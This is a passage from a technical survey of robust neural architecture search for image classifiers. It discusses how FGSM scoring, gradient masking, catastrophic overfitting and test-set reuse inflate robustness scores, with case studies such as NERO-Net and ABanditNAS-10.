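Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Hu and Tang use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's term "regressional Goodhart" for the mild case, in which selection favours candidates whose scores are inflated by ordinary measurement error. The ten candidates above are a more serious case, because the score stops tracking robustness among the architectures that the search tends to select.

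### Test images and their reuse

A robust accuracy R measured on N test images has a standard error of √(R(1 − R)/N). At R = 50%, that is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.8 for 4,000. When all candidates are tested on the same images, part of this error cancels in comparisons between them, because an unusually hard set lowers every score. For two equally robust candidates, the standard error of the difference is √(q/N), where q is the share of images on which their results differ.

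If q is 20%, the error of the difference is 1.4 points when the candidates are tested on the same 1,000 images, compared with 2.2 points when each is tested on its own 1,000. With shared images, the best of 1,000 equally robust candidates would score about 3.2 points too high. Using four times as many images would halve this excess to 1.6 points. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives the same square-root rule in another form, in which the first quarter of the observations produces half of the total bias.

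Most searches also use the same images from start to finish, so lucky gains on those images can accumulate. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the final score exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the search reused 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it reused 256. The gap should be much smaller for an image-classifier search with several thousand images, although nobody has measured it in the same way. Drawing new questions in every round did not improve the final result in the one setting they tried. Testing the start and end points on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about six points.

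Testing a network on new images corrects only for luck in the choice of the original images. If its gradients mislead the attack, they will do so on new images too.

### How large outputs hide the gradient

Gradient masking makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, distinguishes three forms: gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that depend on chance, and gradients that vanish or explode. It examines defences that people designed, but masking can also arise by accident. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree. A search can therefore raise its score slightly through a little masking, then accumulate more masking over many small changes.

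Very large outputs are the simplest cause. A classifier computes one output zᵢ per class and converts the outputs into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zⱼ). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

∇L = Σ pᵢ · ∇(zᵢ − z_y), summed over all wrong classes i

where y is the correct class. Each wrong class thus contributes in proportion to its probability. If the correct class leads the runner-up by a gap Δ, the runner-up's probability is roughly e^(−Δ), which is 0.007 for a gap of 5 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a gap of 20.

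In exact arithmetic this would do no harm, since FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, however, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. The part of the gradient that would lower the correct class's output then becomes zero, and the attack follows only what is left. Beyond a gap of about 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes also round to zero, so the whole gradient and its sign are zero and FGSM returns the image unchanged. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many programs use to save time, this can happen at a gap of about 17.

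Scaling up all of a candidate's outputs widens every gap between them, so its score could rise without any change in how it classifies images.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, show how much this can distort a ranking. They ran 100-step PGD on 15 published CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255. With cross-entropy as the loss, one network kept 79.12% accuracy, the highest of the 15. With a loss based on the difference between two outputs, the same network kept only 40.07%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 39.77%, which ranks it fourteenth. A search that chose among these networks using PGD with cross-entropy would have picked it. For the other 14, accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy was only one to eight points higher than under AutoAttack.

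The fix needs almost no extra computation. Yu and colleagues rescale the outputs before each step of the attack so that the gap has a suitable size, which lowered the misleading result to 40.12%. The rescaled attack can still overestimate robustness, as another of the 15 networks kept 47.05% accuracy under it but only 39.76% under AutoAttack.

This problem can occur without a special defence or adversarial training. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two ordinary networks that recognise marks on ballot papers. After training, the networks often gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1. A third architecture showed a different symptom, in that Auto-PGD did not become steadily stronger as its budget grew.

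### Curved, stepped and random functions

If the loss curves strongly within the budget, FGSM's one large step can pass over an adversarial example. Suppose that moving an input by t changes the score of the correct class to

s(t) = 0.15 − 8t + 80t²

and that a negative score means a wrong answer. At t = 0 the score falls as t rises, so FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves to t = 0.1. The score there is 0.15 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.15, the same as at the start. PGD with steps of 0.025 reaches t = 0.05 after two steps, where the score is −0.05. The gradient was correct at the starting point but useful for only half the distance.

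Starting an attack from random points can reveal such curvature. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, for example, the accuracy of a network found by search fell from 55.06% to 26.92% under FGSM when the attack used ten random starts.

Some layers have no useful gradient. For example, when a layer rounds its input to fixed levels, its output is constant except where it jumps between levels, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Programs often train such networks with a substitute gradient, and an attack that follows the substitute may go in the wrong direction. Serban (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, cites experiments in which networks with binary weights or activations had stronger gradient masking than full-precision ones, which sometimes made them look more robust.

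A random layer makes the network compute a different function on each pass. The attacker computes the gradient for one random draw, and the network then classifies the altered image with another. Averaging the gradient over many draws helps the attacker but takes proportionally more computation.

The table lists design choices that might lead a search to each kind of masking.

| Cause | Possible design choice | State of the evidence |
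|---|---|---|
| Very large outputs | Unrestricted output scale, no normalisation near the end | Zero gradients occur in ordinary networks; the link to these choices is conjecture |
| Strong curvature | Layers that multiply features together, unusual activation functions | Occurs after FGSM training; the link to these layers is conjecture |
| Flat steps | Binary or rounded values | Experiments on binary networks |
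| Randomness | Noise or dropout left on during testing | Known from published defences |
| Repeated computation | One block applied many times in a row | Known from published defences |

None of this evidence comes from a search that moved towards masking step by step. The search space of the two large benchmarks contains no rounding or random operations, so the most plausible causes of masking there are large outputs and curvature. In wider spaces, the simplest precaution is to leave out the problematic operations. Croce and colleagues similarly exclude networks from the RobustBench leaderboard if they have generally zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop that runs during classification.

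### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also learn to defeat one attack during training. Adversarial training with FGSM needs a quarter of the gradient computations of seven-step PGD, which makes it appealing for a search that has to train many candidates. But partway through training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to almost zero while the network still resists FGSM. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter called this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

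Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Between one epoch's measurement and the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network far more often. The comparison below uses two copies saved 100 batches apart, one from before the collapse and one from after.

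| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means that the two attacks change the image in the same direction, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. After the collapse, the FGSM step no longer leads towards adversarial examples. The altered images are no harder to classify than clean ones, so the network in effect gets standard training, which would explain why its clean accuracy rises.

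The training loss does not reveal the collapse. Pan moved the weights gradually from a robust average of earlier weights to the collapsed ones. Along the way, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while the network lost about 70% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD. Training therefore has almost no pressure to undo the change. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, that the network learns to treat the attack's pattern as a trigger, much as a network with a planted backdoor does. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) observed the same collapse with a different one-step attack, so the problem is not specific to FGSM.

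The collapse is dangerous for an architecture search because it raises both clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM. If a search trains and scores its candidates with FGSM, a collapsed network scores higher than its robust earlier version under a weighted sum or F_β, however the two accuracies are weighted, and also dominates it on a Pareto front.

Collapse also depends partly on chance. Pan trained one network four times with an improved one-step method, changing only the random seed, and two of the runs collapsed. The collapsed networks had about 92.5% clean accuracy and 7.5% under AutoAttack, while networks trained by the same method without collapsing had about 80% and 50%. A search that trained each candidate once could therefore rank one design above another merely because its training had failed. This may be why, in *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*,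 the supernet's scores became useless when FGSM was used for both training and scoring.

Scoring with PGD detects many collapsed networks, but a few steps may not be enough. In Pan's run, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse. In one control experiment, a network selected for its 43.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD had 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained networks with more than 20 fast adversarial training methods, three times each, and kept the checkpoint from each run with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on a small validation set. One method, ELLE, averaged 50.74% under that attack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 3.46 points. Under AutoAttack, it averaged 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those AutoAttack figures, but the failure barely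 showed under the ten-step attack used to select the networks.

Wong, Rice and Kolter found that starting FGSM from a random point can prevent the collapse, and that a PGD test on a small batch of training images shows when to stop. *SORA* (2026) describes later methods that add more noise or adapt the step size. Pan's method restores a running average of earlier weights whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. None of four runs on CIFAR-10 ended in collapse, though Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The method doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the running average deteriorates too.

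### Warning signs and what they miss

Three comparisons can reveal that an attack is failing. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) used all three to test its own defence.

PGD can take the same direction as FGSM and then correct it, so it should fool at least as many images. If FGSM fools more, something is wrong with PGD, perhaps its step size or the gradients away from the original image. But comparing the two attacks is little help in judging whether FGSM is reliable. After catastrophic overfitting, PGD is far stronger than FGSM, so the order looks normal even though the FGSM score is badly wrong. If the gradient has vanished completely, both attacks fail equally and the comparison doesn't reveal the problem.

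Gradients give an attacker extra information, so an attack that ignores them should normally be weaker than one that uses them. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues introduced the warning after Square Attack lowered the robust accuracy of one published network by more than ten additional points.

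Counting the individual images that only Square Attack fools is important because comparing the two attacks' totals can miss masking. On the network by Mądry and colleagues described earlier, Square Attack alone left accuracy about eight points higher than the first gradient attack did, so masking could have weakened the gradient attack by that much before the totals looked unusual. Masking may also go undetected in random networks, since randomness weakens both kinds of attack. Images prepared on another network are an alternative, but they miss any weakness that the two networks don't share.

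**Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget.** An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images, 400-step PGD with a large budget defeated every model except one, and the study attributes that model's robustness to masking.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that PGD works at small budgets, because it may get stuck close to the original image but find adversarial examples once it can move further away. A network can also fail the test without gradient masking, either because the steps are too small to use the larger budget or because the network predicts the same class for every input.

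More specific checks also miss some failures. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the gradient with the actual change in the loss when the image moves slightly in ten random directions. This detects missing or incorrect gradients with a few extra forward passes, but it would miss the curved example above, where the gradient at the starting point is correct and FGSM still fails. A low cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions would reveal many cases of catastrophic overfitting, including the network that fell from 43.2% to 7.5%, which had a cosine of 0.055. But another of Pan's collapsed networks had a cosine of 0.854 and 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on its validation images, and only 25.6% under 50-step PGD on the test set. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure that works for all kinds of model.

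A search that rejects candidates with signs of gradient masking will also select for masking that those signs miss. Suppose that ten of 1,000 candidates have masked gradients and that a check detects each one with 90% probability, independently of the others. The check catches all ten in only 35% of searches. In the other 65%, at least one remains, and the search will select a masked candidate if masking still earns the highest score.

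## What stronger attacks show about searched architectures

A stronger attack can reveal three kinds of failure in a search. The winner's robust accuracy may be far lower than expected from its score, even if it is still the best network. Another network may turn out to be more robust, which means the search chose the wrong one. Or the winner's lead may be so small that another training run could reverse the order, so the choice hardly mattered.

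### The NERO-Net search

Valentim and colleagues built NERO-Net to find designs that resist attacks without adversarial training. They ran the search five times on CIFAR-10, for 100 generations each. In each generation, the program made four altered copies of the current design, trained them and used the scores to decide which design to continue from. The five runs scored 2,000 candidates in total. An alteration could add, copy or remove a block of layers, or change a connection or a setting such as the number of filters. The search also evolved the optimiser, learning rate and other training settings.

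Every run started from NSGA-Net, a network from an earlier evolutionary search that had shown some resistance to FGSM. The search space was a looser version of the one NSGA-Net came from. It allowed up to 30 main blocks, and a block could take its input from as far as five blocks back, skipping those in between.

Candidates got standard training on 43,000 images, for 10 minutes by default and 30 at most. Another 3,500 images were used to decide when to stop training, and a further 3,500 to compute the score, which combined clean accuracy with conditional accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 using F_β with β = 4. The time limit stopped many networks' training early. Of the 500 generation winners, 322 used the full 30 minutes, which allowed only about 50 epochs on average. Even so, accuracy under FGSM rose by more than 18 points between the early and the last generations.

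The best network has 26.72 million weights, about eight times as many as NSGA-Net's 3.37 million. Valentim and colleagues trained both designs for 350 epochs with standard training and, separately, for 200 epochs with adversarial training using seven-step PGD. They repeated each training run ten times and tested the trained networks on 10,000 images not used in the search. The table gives the averages, with conditional accuracy for every attack. The L2 budget is 0.5.

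| Attack | NSGA-Net, standard | NERO-Net, standard | NSGA-Net, adversarial | NERO-Net, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.55% | 93.47% | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| L∞ FGSM | 39.73% | 47.88% | 64.93% | 60.09% |
| L∞ PGD-20 | 0.00% | 0.13% | 50.75% | 44.69% |
| L∞ AutoAttack | not tested | not tested | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| L2, one step | 54.99% | 58.35% | 76.25% | 77.88% |
| L2 PGD-20 | 0.28% | 8.69% | 64.45% | 72.83% |
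| L2 AutoAttack, first two attacks only | not tested | not tested | 60.79% | 70.98% |

After standard training, NERO-Net leads by eight points under FGSM. The standard deviation across the ten training runs is only about one point, so the lead is not due to luck, and the search did find a design that resists FGSM better than its starting point. But under PGD-20, NERO-Net classifies only 0.13% of images correctly, or about 12 of the 10,000. Valentim and colleagues themselves write that it would be misleading to call the network robust. The FGSM figure is an extreme case of inflated robustness, but the PGD-20 results are not evidence that the ranking changed, because both networks score so close to zero that their order means little.

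Adversarial training reverses the order under L∞ attacks. NSGA-Net, the starting design, leads the searched network by 6.7 points under AutoAttack. When ordinary errors are also counted, overall accuracy is about 40% for NSGA-Net and 33.96% for the searched network. The search therefore produced a worse network than its starting design for anyone who plans to use adversarial training and expects L∞ attacks.

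The reversal came with the switch to adversarial training, after which NSGA-Net leads even under FGSM, by 4.8 points. The stronger attacks only widened the gap.

Under L2 attacks, NERO-Net leads after both standard and adversarial training, and the one-step attack greatly understates its advantage. After adversarial training, it leads by 1.6 points under the one-step attack, 8.4 under PGD-20 and 10.2 under the shortened AutoAttack. Omitting AutoAttack's last two attacks probably made little difference, since they lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points under L∞. Valentim and colleagues argue that NERO-Net's resistance to L2 attacks and its better results after standard training compensate for its L∞ result. That is reasonable for a user who expects L2 attacks, although the search never measured L2 robustness and another run might not produce the same benefit.

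### Why adversarial training may have reversed the order

Valentim and colleagues suggest two reasons. NERO-Net is much larger, so its training may need more data and time to converge. They also used the same adversarial training recipe for both networks, which may suit small networks better. In preliminary experiments with standard training, they evolved new training settings for the same design and measurably changed its accuracy under attack. They expect this to be possible with adversarial training too.

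The L2 results are some evidence against the idea that NERO-Net simply had too little training. With the same trained weights, NERO-Net scores 6.7 points below NSGA-Net under L∞ attacks but 10.2 points above it under L2 attacks, and its clean accuracy is less than a point lower. An undertrained network would more likely be behind on all three measures. The training recipe could still explain the L∞ gap if it left NERO-Net less well adapted to the L∞ attacks used in training.

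Longer training would test the first explanation, especially if someone also measured accuracy on attacked training images. If that accuracy is low and still rising after 200 epochs, the network needs more training. If it is already high but accuracy on attacked test images is low, the network has overfitted, and more epochs could make it worse. To separate the effect of size from that of design, one could narrow NERO-Net to about 3.4 million weights, widen NSGA-Net to about 27 million, and train all four versions. A test of the recipe would have to tune it equally many times for each design, since tuning it only for NERO-Net would favour that network.

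A third possibility is that resistance to FGSM after standard training poorly predicts robustness after adversarial training. *AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) compared seven designs after both kinds of training. RobNet-free, a version of RobNet without the repeated-cell constraint, ranked last under FGSM after standard training, with 36.99% accuracy, but second under AutoAttack after adversarial training, with 48.56%. Over all seven designs, Spearman's ρ between the two scores is only 0.32. However, across Wu and colleagues' whole search space, including poor designs, ρ was 0.937 with PGD in place of AutoAttack. Adversarially training about 20 NERO-Net candidates with a range of FGSM scores would show which result better describes NERO-Net's search.

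### Evolved networks under iterative attacks

In 2022, the same three researchers had already tested five published evolved networks, one from a search called DENSER and four from NSGA-Net, along with a hand-designed wide residual network, for *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*. All six had standard training. The design of NSGA-M, listed below, later became NERO-Net's starting point. The 50-step attack is a version of PGD without a random start, while the L2 PGD attack uses 50 steps and ten random starts. Accuracies are measured on the whole test set.

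| Network | L∞ FGSM | L∞, 50 steps | L2, one step | L2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENSER | 16.37% | 0.00% | 44.76% | 18.10% |
| NSGA-M | 35.08% | 0.00% | 48.51% | 0.00% |
| NSGA-mA | 52.09% | 0.00% | 61.34% | 0.11% |
| NSGA-mB | 51.86% | 0.00% | 60.61% | 0.00% |
| NSGA-mC | 55.06% | 0.00% | 64.06% | 0.21% |
| Wide residual network | 28.85% | 0.00% | 47.61% | 0.08% |

Under L∞ perturbations, FGSM overstated robustness in every case, and the 50-step attack left no meaningful differences by which to rank the architectures. Under L2 perturbations, DENSER ranked last against a single-step attack but performed far better than the others against multi-step attacks.

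The reason for DENSER's resistance is unknown, and 18.10% may still overstate it. Its L2 accuracy fell from 30.76% with 10 steps to 24.13% with 50 and 21.76% with 100, and ten random starts lowered it further, so the attacks probably still missed some adversarial examples. One possible cause is the way some programs compute L2 steps. They divide the gradient by its length, after adding a small constant to that length to avoid dividing by zero. If the gradient has almost vanished, the constant makes the step much too short, whereas an L∞ step would keep its full size. Repeating the L2 attack with rescaled outputs, and adding an attack that needs no gradients, would show whether the resistance is real.

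The study also found that applying the attack budget in the wrong units can inflate a network's score and change the ranking. The NSGA-Net models rescale each colour channel before the first layer, which makes a given change to the image about four times larger. An attack that works on the rescaled values but keeps a nominal budget of 0.5 is therefore much weaker. Under this weaker L2 PGD attack, NSGA-mC keeps 40.05% accuracy instead of 0.21%. DENSER doesn't rescale its inputs, so its accuracy stays at 18.10% and it falls from first to fourth among the five evolved networks.

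### Nine networks after adversarial training

PGD-20 and AutoAttack give much more similar results on adversarially trained networks. Feng and colleagues report results under both attacks for nine such networks on CIFAR-10. P-DARTS, a successor to DARTS, searches only for clean accuracy.

| Network | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' choice | 60.20% | 52.75% | 49.97% |
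| RACL | 59.29% | 52.18% | 48.59% |
| RobNet-free | 59.22% | 52.09% | 48.56% |
| P-DARTS | 59.12% | 51.32% | 48.52% |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.46% | 50.49% | 47.46% |
| DARTS | 58.74% | 50.45% | 46.79% |
| DSRNA | 54.49% | 49.11% | 44.87% |
| WsrNet | 56.12% | 47.17% | 43.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.64% | 45.86% | 43.22% |

PGD-20 and AutoAttack rank the nine networks in the same order. PGD-20 overestimates every network's robustness, but by similar amounts, from 2.6 to 4.2 points. The FGSM ranking is nearly the same, with a ρ of 0.93 against either attack. It has the same network first but puts DSRNA last instead of seventh. The perfect agreement between PGD-20 and AutoAttack is partly luck, because DenseNet-121 and DARTS differ by only 0.04 points under PGD-20 and could easily have swapped places under AutoAttack.

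Feng and colleagues report CIFAR-100 results for eleven networks under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack. P-DARTS falls from second under PGD-20 to fifth under AutoAttack, and the other ten keep their order. A search using PGD-20 would still have chosen the network that ranks first under AutoAttack.

### Leads too small to matter

RACL leads P-DARTS by 0.86 percentage points under PGD-20 but by only 0.07 under AutoAttack, or 7 images out of 10,000. The AutoAttack lead is too small to justify choosing one network over the other.

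The order reverses in another training run, for which Mok and colleagues report 47.64% for RACL and 48.52% for P-DARTS under AutoAttack. Their results for P-DARTS and four other networks are identical to those in Feng and colleagues' table, so the later table probably reuses them. RACL's results differ by 1.56 points under PGD-20 and 0.95 under AutoAttack, which is enough to change which of the two designs appears more robust.

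Across repeated adversarial training runs, the PGD-20 accuracies of NERO-Net and NSGA-Net have standard deviations of 0.64 and 0.74 points. The difference between one run of each would therefore have a standard deviation of about one point, so a lead of less than two points between single runs is weak evidence that one network is more robust. By this measure, most neighbouring networks in the table above are practically tied.

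Variation between searches adds to the uncertainty. *TRNAS* (2025), which scores designs without training them, reports 20 repetitions of its search. The chosen networks averaged 52.96% under PGD-20, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points. Feng and colleagues ran their search twice and got an average of 51.98%, but their main table gives the single result of 52.75% because papers in this field conventionally report the best architecture. At 51.98%, their method would rank behind RACL and RobNet-free under PGD-20.

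Two networks with similar scores can also swap ranks when the attack changes. In *RNAS-CL* (2023), one searched network leads a competitor, DN-121-R, by 53.52% to 53.07% under the Carlini–Wagner attack but trails it by 46.89% to 47.75% under AutoAttack. A search that chose the wrong one of these two would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy under either attack.

### ABanditNAS-10, from first to last

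Ou and colleagues compared eleven adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, many of which also appear in the table above. ABanditNAS-10, which came from another robust search, has the highest accuracy under FGSM, at 81.31%, compared with 62.45% for the next best network. It ranks seventh under PGD-20, at 50.51%, and last under AutoAttack, at 16.03%, which is 27 points below ResNet-18.

The other ten networks have the same order under PGD-20 and AutoAttack, and ρ over all eleven is still 0.91. But a search that scored these networks with FGSM would have kept the worst one. Scoring with PGD-20 would have avoided that mistake, but ABanditNAS-10 would still have looked about as robust as DenseNet-121, which scores 47.46% under AutoAttack.

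Two further results in the same paper suggest gradient masking in ABanditNAS-10. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowers its accuracy by 4.8 points, while no other network loses more than 1.2. Its accuracy is also only 67.80% on adversarial images made by attacking ARNAS, Ou and colleagues' own network, compared with 81.31% under a direct FGSM attack. Images made by attacking a different network normally do less damage than a direct attack. The ARNAS images were made with PGD-20 rather than FGSM, which may explain part of the difference, but the direct FGSM attack clearly missed many adversarial examples.

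### The reversal on Tiny-ImageNet

Feng and colleagues' network shows a similar pattern on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. Its accuracy is higher than P-DARTS's under FGSM (32.81% vs. 24.36%) but lower under PGD-20 (15.72% vs. 22.74%). Both differences are far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images. Among the eleven networks they list for this dataset, it ranks first under FGSM and seventh under PGD-20.

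A drop of 17 points between the two attacks is unusual for this dataset. In *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models* (2024), several other searched networks, including the paper's own DONAS-AT, drop by only about two points. However, three networks in other papers have larger drops than Feng and colleagues' network.

| Network | Results from | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 | Drop in points |
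|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DARTS | Mok and colleagues | 45.94% | 24.36% | 22.74% | 1.6 |
| AdvRush | Mok and colleagues | 45.42% | 25.20% | 23.58% | 1.6 |
| Wide residual network | Ou and colleagues | 52.10% | 27.82% | 24.83% | 3.0 |
| Feng and colleagues' choice | Feng and colleagues | 53.92% | 32.81% | 15.72% | 17.1 |
| TRNAS | *TRNAS* | 54.69% | 42.54% | 18.48% | 24.1 |
| ARNAS | Ou and colleagues | 54.18% | 50.00% | 21.49% | 28.5 |
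| SWAP | *TRNAS* | 51.28% | 40.85% | 11.88% | 29.0 |

The four networks with large drops are the best four under FGSM and the worst four under PGD-20. Ou and colleagues count it in ARNAS's favour that FGSM almost never defeats it. Given its result under PGD-20, it is more likely that FGSM failed as an attack than that ARNAS is robust.

The design alone doesn't seem to cause the drop on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues' network loses 7.5 points between FGSM and PGD-20, and P-DARTS loses 7.8. On ImageNet, both lose 7.9. Something about the training or testing on Tiny-ImageNet must therefore contribute.

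Catastrophic overfitting during training could be the cause, and it would also fit the high clean accuracy of all four networks. But Ou and colleagues, like *TRNAS*, trained with seven-step PGD rather than a one-step attack, and the wide residual network in the table has high clean accuracy without a large drop.

Differences between training runs may also be a factor. Feng and colleagues report the same P-DARTS results as Mok and colleagues, to the last digit, so the comparison probably mixes networks from different experiments. *TRNAS* notes that robustness on this dataset usually peaks around epoch 65 of 90, so it matters when a researcher saves the network. For the most robust of several earlier fast training methods, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) reports about 17% under AutoAttack at the best epoch and 14% at the last. That three-point drop is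 less than half of the deficit under PGD-20, and saving the network too late wouldn't explain its high FGSM accuracy.

The measurements may also contain an error. In the same set of results, DARTS has exactly the same clean and FGSM accuracy as P-DARTS on Tiny-ImageNet. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, WsrNet scores 84.20% under PGD-20 but 76.67% under FGSM, although PGD-20 should be the stronger attack.

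Nobody has established the cause. Feng and colleagues note the lower PGD-20 accuracy but don't explain it. If the trained weights still exist, rerunning FGSM from several random starts and then running AutoAttack would show whether the FGSM figure is correct and how robust the network is. Finding the cause would require training this network and P-DARTS several times with the same code and running both attacks after every epoch. If a gap between the two accuracies opened suddenly in some runs, that would point to a training collapse. If the gap appeared in every run of the searched network and never for P-DARTS, the design would be at least partly responsible on this dataset.

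## Scores computed without running an attack

A search can score a network by measuring how sharply its output responds to small changes of any kind in an image, whereas an attack looks for one harmful change and can miss it. Such a score doesn't depend on an attack's settings, and some versions don't need a trained network. But the score doesn't count misclassified images, so relating it to robust accuracy requires a further assumption.

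### The Jacobian norm

The Jacobian of a network is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input value. Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, turn it into a score for gradient-based searches. If a perturbation δ is small, output k changes by about Jₖ · δ, where Jₖ is row k of the Jacobian. Hölder's inequality limits the size of this product to ε‖Jₖ‖_q for every δ within the budget. Under an L∞ budget, q is 1 and the norm is the sum of the absolute derivatives. Under an L2 budget, q is 2 and it is the square root of their summed squares. The score averages this limit over K outputs and N images, with a minus sign so that less sensitive networks score higher:

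R = −(ε/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ ‖Jₖ(xᵢ)‖_q

A network with two outputs can give the same answers as the earlier classifier with the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5:

f₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ for class A

f₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 for class B

The difference f₁ − f₂ is the earlier score. The rows of the Jacobian are (2, −1) and (−1, 1), with absolute sums of 3 and 2, so for an L∞ budget of 0.1

R = −0.1 × (3 + 2)/2 = −0.25

The earlier FGSM step from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.5) lowers f₁ from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises f₂ from 0.4 to 0.6. The average size of the two changes is 0.25, so the limit is exact for this linear network. For a deep network, the limit is only an approximation because the derivatives change within the budget.

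Even in the linear case, R alone doesn't determine whether the class changes, because that also depends on the gap between the outputs, which is 0.2 at the starting point. Halving both outputs would improve R to −0.125 without changing any prediction. Adding 10x₁ to both would also leave every prediction the same, but R would fall to −1.15. Comparing candidates by R therefore means assuming that they have outputs of similar scale, as well as nearly constant derivatives within the budget.

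Hosseini and colleagues adjust the architecture to minimise the classification loss minus γR, where γ sets how much weight robustness gets. The loss term discourages networks from simply shrinking their outputs, because small outputs mean uncertain predictions.

### Certified bounds

*DSRNA* also defines a score based on certification, which covers every perturbation within a given radius, including those that no attack would find. The exact safe radius is too hard to compute, so the method bounds the output of each block of layers between two linear functions of its input. For example, if the input z of a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 2, the output lies between ⅔z and ⅔(z + 1). Chaining these bounds gives lower and upper bounds for the whole network, and the lower bound is the score. During the search, the method multiplies each block's bounds by its mixing weight, so the score has a gradient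 with respect to the architecture.

Each enclosure adds slack. At z = 0 the ReLU unit outputs exactly 0, but the two lines allow anything from 0 to 0.67. The slack accumulates from layer to layer, so a deep design could score below a shallow one only because its limits are looser. The ranking is reliable only if the slack is similar for all candidates.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that maximising such certified measures gives strong guarantees of finding robust architectures. But a certificate holds only for the network and weights used to compute it. During the search, these are the mixture of operations and its current weights, so the certificate no longer applies once a discrete design has been extracted and retrained. Computing gradients of the certified bound is also slow in large search spaces, so they offer the Jacobian score as an alternative.

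### Curvature of the loss

A small gradient at the image doesn't rule out a steep fall nearby. Suppose that moving an input by t changes the score of the correct class to

s(t) = 0.15 − t − 80t²

The slope at t = 0 is only −1, so a linear estimate gives a positive score of 0.05 at the budget t = 0.1, but the true score there is −0.75.

AdvRush, the search by Mok and colleagues, therefore adds a penalty for curvature to the DARTS loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. For a CIFAR-10 image this matrix has more than nine million entries, so AdvRush estimates the eigenvalue from two gradients:

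λ_max ≈ ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖ / h, where z = sign(∇L(x)) / ‖sign(∇L(x))‖

The same calculation on s(t) with h = 0.1 shows the slope changing from −1 to −17, or 160 per unit, which is the true curvature.

The point x + hz is an FGSM image with a budget of h/√3,072 on CIFAR-10. AdvRush therefore takes the same step as FGSM but measures how much the gradient changes along it, so it can miss curvature in other directions. The theory behind the score assumes that the gradient points along the direction of strongest curvature. Feng and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 measurements in which the cosine between these two directions was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, so the assumption is much safer for adversarially trained networks.

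The supplement to *AdvRush* compares its final network with others from the DARTS family. After adversarial training, Mok and colleagues report accuracy under PGD-20 of 53.07% for AdvRush, 52.03% for DARTS searched for the same length of time, and 46.87% for the PGD Search variant. With a different weight-decay setting, AdvRush reaches 54.61% and DARTS 53.14%. These results suggest that the penalty does no harm, but the leads over DARTS, 1.0 and 1.5 points, are close to the chance differences between single training runs.

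### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that caused it. If the loss has a constant λ, an attack with budget ε can raise it by at most λε. RACL, described by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, searches for designs with a low estimate of this constant:

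λ ≤ C · Π Σ β Σ αₒλₒ

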